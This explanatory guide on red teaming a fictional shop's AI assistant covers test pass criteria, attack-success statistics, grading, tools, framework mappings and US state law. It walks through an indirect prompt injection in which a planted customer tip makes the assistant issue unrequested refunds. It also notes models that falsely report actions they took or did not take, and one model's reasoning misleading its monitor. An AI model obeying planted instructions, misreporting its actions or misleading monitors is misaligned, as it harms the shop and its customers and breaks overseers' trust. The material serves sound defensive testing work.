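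Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI red teaming looks for flaws in models and neglects the organisations, users and other software around them. Red teaming began as a way to challenge a plan's assumptions, and they want it to cover a system's whole life, from the decision to build it to its retirement. Early on, a red team would ask whether the job needs AI at all.

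This is a fair criticism of testing from a list of banned words. It applies less to Microsoft, which attacks whole applications, or to OWASP's guide, where three of the four phases go beyond the model. Also, if a planning meeting counts as red teaming, a company could say it had red-teamed its product without sending it a single hostile message. Larkfield has already asked whether the assistant should handle refunds, as part of NIST's Map function, and calling that discussion a red team would add little. Majumdar and colleagues are more convincing about timing, because a tester who saw the plan for customers' tips could have objected before anyone connected the tips to the search.

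### What counts as a failed test

Suppose a tester gets the assistant to reveal another customer's address. The guide treats a single successful injection as a possible vulnerability and recommends further attempts to see whether it can be reproduced. Larkfield tolerates no leaks, so one repeatable leak is enough to fail the test.

The tester first has to establish that the address was leaked, because models also invent addresses. Larkfield can fill a test copy of its database with fictional customers who have unusual addresses, such as 19 Marmalade Wharf. If that address appears in a stranger's chat, the assistant almost certainly got it from the database. The leak is then real even if the tester never repeats it. The OWASP AI Exchange similarly warns against dismissing a result with a severe impact just because it is rare.

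The AI Exchange's general rule is that a test fails if the harm is too severe to accept, given how likely someone is to send the input. It tells testers to assume that attackers already know the attack, so the likelihood is high for a message typed into the chat. The likelihood of a planted tip depends on whether the attacker can get it onto the page without anyone noticing. If an alarm would let staff stop an unusual refund before the money left, Larkfield might accept a weakness that it would otherwise have to fix.

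Tests for false or harmful answers should usually measure how often errors occur as well as how severe they are. Every assistant will sometimes give a wrong delivery date, and a rule that failed it for one mistake would keep it from ever launching. But a single average can hide a dangerous error. If 20 answers in 1,000 are wrong about delivery and one is wrong about a pressure cooker, the assistant is 97.9% accurate, but a customer who follows the pressure cooker answer could still be scalded. Larkfield should score each subject separately against its own written tolerance.

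Testing for bias requires comparing groups. When Microsoft tested an image generator for gender bias, it used prompts that didn't state anyone's gender, sent each one 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. One picture of a male boss with a female secretary would have shown very little. For Larkfield, testers could write 200 complaints about damaged goods, make a second version of each in imperfect English and compare the refund rates. The facts in each pair have to match, because differences in the damage described could also affect the refund rates.

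How strict these rules are should depend on how bad the result is and whether someone can cause it at will, not on whether the failure is one of safety or security. A wrong answer that could kill someone deserves as strict a standard as a data leak, but Larkfield can tolerate a customer occasionally extracting a harmless line of the system prompt. The right pass mark also depends on where the system is used, and the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes guidance on choosing a good enough score and the amount of testing for different contexts.

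### What six successes in 200 attempts mean

A model can give different replies to the same message. Developers can lower a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, but *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) cites evidence that identical queries can get inconsistent answers even at a temperature of zero. A tester therefore learns very little from seeing an attack fail once.

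Suppose Larkfield's testers make 200 attempts to obtain an undeserved refund and six succeed. The attack success rate is 6 ÷ 200, or 3%. Another 200 attempts might produce three successes or ten, so the testers should also give a range. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small rates. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of attempts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

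(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.03 and n = 200, this comes to 0.039 ± 0.025, or about 1.4% to 6.4%. If testers repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.6% to 5.4% here. It is misleading when no attempt succeeds, because it then gives a range from zero to zero, even though a run of failed attempts doesn't prove that the attack never works.

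The interval matters when Larkfield checks a repair. If two attempts in 200 succeed after the repair, the observed rate falls from 3% to 1%. But the new interval, about 0.3% to 3.6%, overlaps the old one considerably. The drop could easily be luck, and the testers would need many more attempts to be sure that the repair had helped.

An attacker who succeeds on 3% of attempts has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts, because the chance that all 50 fail is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. If Larkfield limits each customer to 50 messages a day, and each attempt takes one message, an attacker can make all 50 attempts in one day. Using the ends of the Wilson interval instead of 3% gives a range of about 51% to 96% for the chance of at least one success.

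A clean result can leave a substantial risk. Testers who see no success in 200 independent attempts can be about 95% confident only that the true success rate is below roughly 1.5%, because at that rate all 200 would fail about 5% of the time. Someone with 50 attempts at the same rate would still have about a 53% chance of succeeding at least once.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is often untrue in practice. Suppose the 200 attempts consisted of 20 wordings, each tried ten times, and all six successes came from one wording. An attacker who knows that wording, which worked in 60% of its attempts, will almost certainly succeed within 50 tries. An attacker who picks one of the 20 at random and keeps repeating it has only about a 5% chance of succeeding. The 78% figure is wrong for both attackers, so testers should report the results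 for each wording as well as the total.

Attempts within the same conversation may also not be independent. An assistant that has just refused a request may be more likely to refuse the next one, or an attacker may gradually persuade it to comply over ten messages. Larkfield might lock an account after several suspicious requests, which would stop the attacker before the fiftieth try. The supplier might also change the model halfway through the test. Testers can reduce these problems by starting each attempt in a new chat, recording the model version, and testing long conversations separately.

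Rates from different applications are also hard to compare. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) points out that a success rate is specific to a particular session and depends on whether the attacks suit the application. A bank's chatbot could look very secure against attacks that had nothing to do with banking. Likewise, a supplier's claim that its model resists 99% of attacks is little evidence that the model would resist attempts to extract a refund, unless the tests included some.

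### Who or what grades the output

The most reliable graders are often simple programs. Larkfield can check the test payment log to see whether the assistant paid a refund, and search replies for 19 Marmalade Wharf to detect a leak. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends pairing each attack with a check of this kind, and notes that checking what happened downstream usually works better than scanning the model's words. An assistant may write that it has issued a refund when it hasn't, or issue one without mentioning it.

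A simple search can't find every dangerous answer about a pressure cooker, because such answers can be phrased in too many ways. A second model can grade thousands of replies cheaply. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that this works well for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but less reliably in specialised fields such as medicine. Sometimes the grader also needs local knowledge. OWASP's guide describes a test in which a Japanese carmaker's chatbot, asked in English, gave the legal alcohol limits of English-speaking countries. A grader unfamiliar with Japanese law could have passed the answer, since it was fluent and correct for those countries.

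A grader can miss a real failure (a false negative) or report one that didn't happen (a false positive). Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous answer in 30 of 1,000 test chats, and a model grader catches 90% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Safe answers | 19 | 951 | 970 |
| Total | 46 | 954 | 1,000 |

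The grader reports a failure rate of 4.6% when the true rate is 3%, and about four in ten of its flags are wrong. Dangerous answers are rare, so even a small error rate on safe answers produces many false alarms. A Wilson interval wouldn't reveal the problem, because it accounts for sampling error, not the grader's mistakes.

People can check all 46 flagged answers in an afternoon. Finding the three missed ones is harder, since a random sample of 100 unflagged answers would probably contain none of them. Larkfield can instead mix in answers it already knows are dangerous and count how many the grader catches. If it knows the grader's catch rate and false-alarm rate, it can correct the reported rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate, then dividing by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate: (0.046 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or about 3%.

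Model graders have another weakness in security tests, because their input includes the attacker's text. An instruction that makes the assistant misbehave might also make the grader report that nothing went wrong, much as Mythos 5's written reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor. Larkfield should base security verdicts on logs wherever it can.

Human graders make mistakes too, and may disagree about what counts as rude or harmful. Two people can grade the same 50 replies separately and discuss the differences before dividing up the rest. The work can also be unpleasant. Some of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed spent long hours labelling violent or pornographic material, and most of their employers offered no formal psychological support. Most of what Larkfield's testers read will be about kettles, but anyone who tests for abuse or self-harm should be able to stop and get help.

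### Testing tools and their labels

Three open-source tools can automate much of this work. Garak, now maintained by NVIDIA, sends a model large sets of prepared attacks. PyRIT, from Microsoft's red team, lets testers combine sets of prompts, ways of disguising them, automated conversations and graders. Promptfoo scans models and applications for weaknesses, and its developer has also published *OWASP Red Teaming*, a guide to help teams start using OWASP's procedure.

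Labels show which framework entries a test covers. Garak's tags for its attack sets include OWASP numbers such as LLM01, and promptfoo lets a tester request tests by OWASP number. PyRIT is organised more around types of harm and methods of attack, and Microsoft's team adds ATLAS techniques when it describes a case. The labels save time when a customer or auditor asks what Larkfield has done about prompt injection.

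A label shows only how somebody chose to classify a test. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' examples, a jailbreak hidden in a picture has the ATLAS number for prompt injection, while a typed jailbreak has the number for jailbreaks. Labels also depend on the edition, because OWASP renumbered most of its list in 2026. A tool that still uses the 2025 numbers will file excessive agency tests under LLM06 instead of LLM03. Larkfield should check which edition a tool follows before copying its labels into a report.

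A scan can cover all ten OWASP entries and still test each one thinly. If it makes 200 attempts, 20 per entry, and none succeeds, the true success rate for any one entry could still be nearly 14%, by the same calculation that gave 1.5% for 200 attempts. That figure applies only to the kinds of attack in the set. A prepared test for excessive agency won't include Larkfield's refund tool, its £50 limit or its customers' tips unless somebody adds them.

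OWASP's guide warns that many of these tools are built to test a model alone or through a web interface. It adds that passing most of a tool's tests doesn't make a model secure, and that failing them doesn't prove it insecure, since the tests may suit a different kind of model. *AI Red Teaming Design*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares choosing tools to planning a mock bank robbery. A tester who brings lockpicks can test the doors, but may look too suspicious to find out whether the staff would let a friendly stranger in.

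The same caution applies to buying a test. OWASP has published criteria for telling serious testing from "jailbreak-only" offerings. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, the warning signs include stock jailbreaks presented as original work, promises of complete coverage, and scores that nobody can reproduce. For agents, the criteria call for measures such as how often the system makes an unsafe tool call. Larkfield could ask each bidder how it would test the refund tool and rule out any that talk only about what the assistant might write.

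Testers can distrust automated tools too much. Eleven of the red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed had high hopes for such tools but didn't rely on the ones available, often because they found them inaccurate or unsuited to the job. One who did use AI had ChatGPT rewrite a few good pieces of false information into many variants, which let a small team test far more than it could have written by hand. Larkfield could do the same. Once a tester finds a tip that triggers a refund, a tool can produce a hundred rewordings, try each one ten times and rerun the set whenever the supplier changes the model.

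## Reporting findings and judging what was covered

Larkfield's tests have produced hundreds of transcripts, but most of the people who must act on them will read only the findings. Each finding records one failure in enough detail for an engineer to reproduce it and for a director to decide how much it matters.

### A complete finding: the unauthorised refund

The finding below covers the kettle thief's planted tip. The testers used a private copy of the shop, and the results are invented.

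| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | A customer's tip can make the assistant refund an undamaged product |
| Evidence | Testers posted a tip containing an instruction, then asked an ordinary question about kettles from an account with a £45 kettle order. They tried 20 wordings ten times each, always in a new chat. The payment log shows six refunds, all from wording 14. Attachments: transcripts, retrieved passages, tool calls, model and software versions |
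| People and assets affected | The refund budget; customers who receive refunds they never requested; the staff who have to reverse them |
| Safety or security | Security: someone planted the instruction to get money, and Larkfield bears the loss |
| Severity | High (likelihood 4 × impact 3 = 12). One tip can affect every chat that retrieves it, so it could cause more than three unrequested refunds in a day, enough for Larkfield to switch off the tool |
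| OWASP | LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection; LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency (LLM06 in the 2025 edition) |
| ATLAS, release 2026.07 | AML.T0051.001 (indirect prompt injection); AML.T0053 (agent tool invocation); AML.T0048.000 (financial harm) |
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Measure 2.7, on security and resilience |
| Fix | The search no longer covers customers' tips. The payment code rejects any refund unless the customer has clicked a "request refund" button outside the chat |
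| Retest | In 200 repeat attempts, the search never returned the tip and no refund went out. Testers then put wording 14 directly into a help page. The model requested a refund in 58 of 100 chats, and the payment code rejected all 58 |
| Remaining risk | A customer who clicks the button and lies can still collect up to £50 a month. The head of customer service has accepted this |

The payment log is used as evidence because a model's account of what it did can be false. In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) tested a chatbot built on Llama-3-8b, a small Meta model from 2024, by giving it an email with hidden commands. The chatbot replied that it had made the sender an administrator, then printed what looked like a list of users and passwords. The paper reports that the model carried out the commands, though it describes no tool that would have let the chatbot change anyone's privileges.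 The model certainly followed the attacker's instructions, but to report a stolen database as well, a tester would need to show that the passwords were real.

The severity score also comes from Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, who rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them. Scores of 20 or more are critical, 12 to 19 high, 6 to 11 medium, and below 6 low. If another Larkfield tester rated the impact of the refunds as 2, the score would be 8 and the finding would drop to medium. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that the scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement, so the reason given for a score is more useful than the score itself.

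The two retests checked different fixes. Removing tips from the search kept the instruction from reaching the model, so the 200 clean attempts did not test the payment code. The help-page test did, and it also showed that the model is as easy to fool as before. Larkfield's engineers need to know that before they give the model another tool.

Retest results should include counts as well as percentages. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz ran 50 hostile prompts three times each, then removed markup from incoming documents and put markers around the emails. They report that the attack success rate fell from 80% to 15%. Each of their five categories had ten prompts, or 30 attempts, so one category's starting rate of 85% would mean 25.5 successes. The percentages are probably rounded, and the raw counts would have made that clear.

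### A dangerous answer with no attacker

Suppose a tester plays a hurried cook in 300 chats, and in two of them the assistant says that the pressure cooker's lid can come off straight away. The tester's report would give the two transcripts as evidence and list the cook and anyone else in the kitchen as the people at risk. It would cite OWASP entry LLM07:2026 Misinformation (LLM09 in the 2025 edition) and NIST subcategory Measure 2.6, on safety. The ATLAS field would be blank because nobody attacked the assistant.

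The tester should write "none: no attacker" in that field so readers know it wasn't forgotten. The tester first needs to check which passages the assistant had retrieved, in case a stranger had edited the help page.

A finding can be overlooked if one of its fields is empty. If Larkfield's security team sorts its work by ATLAS technique, the pressure cooker answer won't appear on the list, even though it is more likely than the refund to put someone in hospital. The severity scale has a similar weakness. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz base likelihood on how much skill and equipment an attack requires, but an honest question requires neither. Larkfield would do better to estimate how often customers ask such questions. If 2,000 chats a year are about opening a pressure cooker and the assistant answers dangerously in two of every 300, it will give about 13 dangerous answers a year.

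If Larkfield's code starts displaying the manufacturer's instructions and the correct warning appears in each of 300 new chats, the testers can be about 95% confident that the warning would be missing from fewer than 1% of such chats. That could still mean up to 20 failures a year, so the finding should stay open for further testing.

### What the mappings connect

A mapping links entries in one document to entries in another. Larkfield's refund finding includes a small one, because it labels the same failure with OWASP, ATLAS and NIST numbers. Mappings save work when readers use different documents. A security analyst can look up the ATLAS techniques, and a risk manager can look up the NIST subcategory.

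OWASP's 2025 edition gave links to other frameworks within each entry. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition replaces them with one appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks and specifies the version of each:

| Publisher | Frameworks in the appendix |
|---|---|
| MITRE | ATLAS; ATT&CK; CWE, a catalogue of common software weaknesses |
| NIST | AI RMF; Generative AI Profile |
| OWASP | Top 10 for Agentic Applications; a list of data security risks; a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities |
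| Cloud Security Alliance | AI Controls Matrix |

The OWASP GenAI Security Project also publishes a much larger mapping, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026). Released on 1 September, it links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act. Larkfield could use it to identify the controls a customer's auditor is likely to ask about after seeing a prompt injection finding.

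Specifying versions keeps a reference's meaning fixed when somebody revises the cited document, but the mapping goes out of date. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so an appendix published in August can't include a technique that MITRE adds in November.

### How a mapping can mislead

Larkfield's refund is one problem, but it has two OWASP entries and three ATLAS techniques, so a manager who added up the labels would count five. Larkfield should count findings and use the labels to search them. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a glossary page from a company that sells risk-management software, states that OWASP's two lists "map cleanly" to NIST's framework and the EU AI Act, but the refund's labels are messier than that.

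Two careful testers could also file the same attack on a tool under different entry numbers. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) discusses the "rug pull", in which a tool turns malicious once people trust it, as the fake Postmark tool did. The paper finds that a rug pull fits several entries in OWASP's agentic list but matches none of them precisely.

A link between an OWASP entry and an ATLAS technique can be right for one case and wrong for another under the same entry. OWASP's misinformation entry is sensibly linked to the ATLAS technique in which a criminal publishes malicious software under a name that a model invented. The pressure cooker answer is also misinformation, but it didn't involve that technique. If Larkfield's reporting tool fills in ATLAS numbers automatically from the OWASP entry, its record of the pressure cooker answer will include an attack that never took place.

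A report can also cite the wrong entry number when an edition changes. Anyone who copied the incorrect table in Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* would file the pressure cooker answer under LLM08 instead of LLM07. Writing the entry's name beside its number, as in "LLM07:2026 Misinformation", lets a reader spot such a mistake.

Two documents can use the same label but cover very different amounts. A mapping can match the supply chain entries in OWASP, ATLAS and NIST, but Zhou and colleagues found that the OWASP and ATLAS entries deal with malicious components, and NIST's with components from other companies. None of the three requires a supplier to let customers verify which model answered a request or how many tokens they are paying for. Larkfield could mark "supply chain" as covered in all three documents and still be unable to tell whether its supplier had swapped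 in a cheaper model.

### Four published comparisons

Several research teams have compared the documents more systematically. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) rated existing frameworks in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, written for Cisco, which sells AI security products. Shen and colleagues, of the research group Vulcan, studied the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz compared the frameworks before proposing their own way of assessing a system. Zhou and colleagues included a comparison in their review of models supplied as online services.

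| Study | Method | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Rated each framework "yes", "partial" or "no" on seven dimensions | ATLAS and OWASP cover AI security but not content safety. NIST's taxonomy of attacks gets "partial" on six dimensions |
| Shen and colleagues | Listed possible failures from MCP's specification, then checked which ones existing frameworks described | Both OWASP lists cover MCP threats partially and NIST's AI RMF not at all |
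| Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz | Named one main limitation per framework | NIST is not prescriptive, ATLAS has no assessment steps, and OWASP covers only LLMs |
| Zhou and colleagues | Checked entries and clauses against six security goals | OWASP and ATLAS cover resource abuse and NIST does not. All three only partly cover whether customers get the service they pay for |

Some of the verdicts depend on which document the researchers chose. The NIST column in Cisco's table is for AI 100-2, the taxonomy of attacks, rather than the AI RMF, which Cisco criticises in an appendix for lacking the day-to-day detail that security teams need. Shen and colleagues assessed ATT&CK instead of ATLAS, and concluded that it can't express attacks made through the text a model reads. That conclusion doesn't apply to ATLAS, which covers such attacks.

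Cisco's December 2025 report gives Cisco's own framework a "yes" on all seven dimensions, but a few of its ratings are hard to defend. It gives ATLAS a "no" for agents and tools, although MITRE had added a batch of techniques for attacking agents in autumn 2025. It gives OWASP a "no" for attacks that use pictures or sound, although OWASP's 2025 edition describes an instruction hidden in an image.

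Cisco's framework covers more harmful content than OWASP's list, with 25 categories that include false statements and unauthorised medical advice. The pressure cooker answer would fit the category for hallucinations and misinformation. However, Cisco places all 25 under one of its 19 "objectives", which it defines as an attacker's goals. A Larkfield tester would therefore have to record an accidental error as an attacker's goal, as with ATLAS.

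Shen and colleagues used the strictest filter of the four. They kept a threat only if they could find a documented attack, in a laboratory or in real use, and ended up with 38 categories. That makes their list more credible, but it is little help in judging NIST, which never set out to catalogue threats to a protocol.

Zhou and colleagues published the clearest rule for their ratings. A framework covers a goal if it lists concrete threats or requirements, and partly covers it if it offers only general governance or a related category. The review names the entries behind most of its ratings, so readers can check those. But it rates OWASP's 2025 edition, which OWASP had already replaced, and gives ATLAS numbers without naming the release. It also excludes false answers that involve no adversary, as in the pressure cooker example, so a framework could get a perfect rating without addressing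 them.

All four comparisons rest mainly on the researchers' own reading of the documents. Each also introduces a new framework, taxonomy or set of goals, which gives the researchers a reason to look for gaps in existing ones. The gaps may still be real, and the studies' findings overlap on some of them, such as the lack of practical detail in NIST's framework. The specific omissions they identify deserve more trust than their overall scores because readers can check the omissions against the original documents.

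A more convincing study would start with a few hundred real findings. Independent reviewers could classify each one under all three documents and count how often they disagreed or found no suitable entry. Larkfield could do the same with its own findings.

### "We comply with the OWASP Top 10"

A business customer asks whether Larkfield's assistant is secure, and a salesperson replies that it complies with the OWASP Top 10. That could mean anything from an engineer having read the list to testers having found and fixed failures under every entry. OWASP sets no minimum number of tests and no acceptable success rate, so the assistant has no standard to meet. CyberSaint likewise says that neither of OWASP's lists is a compliance framework.

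The other two documents can't support such a claim either, and none of the three certifies a system. ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks, so a company can't comply with it. NIST lets organisations choose which of its 72 outcomes to pursue, so two companies that both "follow the AI RMF" may have done very different work.

A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, shows that an outside auditor has examined how a company runs its AI work. This is useful, but Zhou and colleagues found that the standard's controls address most of their security goals only at the level of the management system. An auditor could therefore approve Larkfield's procedures without anyone testing how the assistant responds to a refund request.

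A buyer or auditor will learn more by asking for:

- the edition or release of each document, and the version of the application and model that the testers used
- the number of attempts for each type of failure, how many succeeded, and who or what graded them
- the entries that nobody tested, with the reasons
- the risk tolerances, and evidence that the company wrote them down before testing began
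- the tests that involved ordinary users and no attacker
- one complete finding, with its logs and retest
- the risks that remain, and the name of the person who accepted them

Larkfield may not want to share the exact wording that obtained a refund, which is reasonable until the fault is fixed. It could instead show the test on a video call or let the buyer's own tester try it. The buyer can also ask to see the payment code reject a £51 refund.

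The salesperson could then make a narrower claim that somebody can check: "In November 2026 we made 200 attempts to obtain a refund through planted text. Six succeeded. We changed the payment code, and it has since blocked every such request in our tests." The buyer learns far more from this than from a claim of full compliance, though it sounds less impressive.

Checking such claims across a whole industry is harder, because auditors have no agreed method. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Protocols for auditing AI companies and verifying the security of their systems ranked seventh among the most important priorities, and the agenda treats them as still to be developed. Specifications for the most rigorous kind of red teaming ranked second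 in a separate list ordered by cost-effectiveness.

Three of the agenda's authors, including the lead author, work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming and audits. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendations and that its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND, the research organisation that employs several of the other authors, had independent reviewers check for signs of bias. The exact rankings are weak evidence because the group was small and Irregular has a commercial interest. The claim that auditors lack a shared method is easier to believe because it matches what buyers find when they try to compare two suppliers' test reports.

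### The NIST framework in US state law

NIST's framework is voluntary, but a legislature can give it legal force by naming it in a statute. Colorado did so in its 2024 AI Act, which covered AI used for important decisions about people. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act required companies using such systems to take "reasonable care", which they could demonstrate by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with the NIST AI RMF.

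That benefit is gone because Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the act, on 14 May 2026, before those duties had started to apply. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists the removed provisions, including the duty of care, the annual impact assessments and the obligation to maintain a risk management programme. LawFuel confirms that programmes aligned with NIST's framework were among the requirements removed. Older guides that recommend the framework as a legal defence in Colorado are out of date.

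The new law is about transparency, documentation and consumers' rights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives its starting date as 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it. The law applies when automated technology materially influences a decision in an area such as employment, housing, insurance or healthcare. A decision about a kettle refund is unlikely to count, so the law would probably not apply to Larkfield's assistant even if the company sold to customers in Colorado.

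Texas gave NIST's work a narrower role in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, as enacted in 2025. The act protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. It offers similar protection for violations found through red teaming. These protections give companies a reason to look for their own failures and keep good records of them. But the act mostly bans building or using AI for particular harmful purposes, and it doesn't make NIST's framework a general standard for safe or secure software.

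For Larkfield, a contract could matter more than either state's law. If Larkfield promises a business customer in writing that it follows the NIST framework but has no documented risk tolerances, the customer may argue that Larkfield broke the agreement. It would be safer to promise particular outcomes, such as Measure 2.6 and Measure 2.7, and attach the test results that support them.
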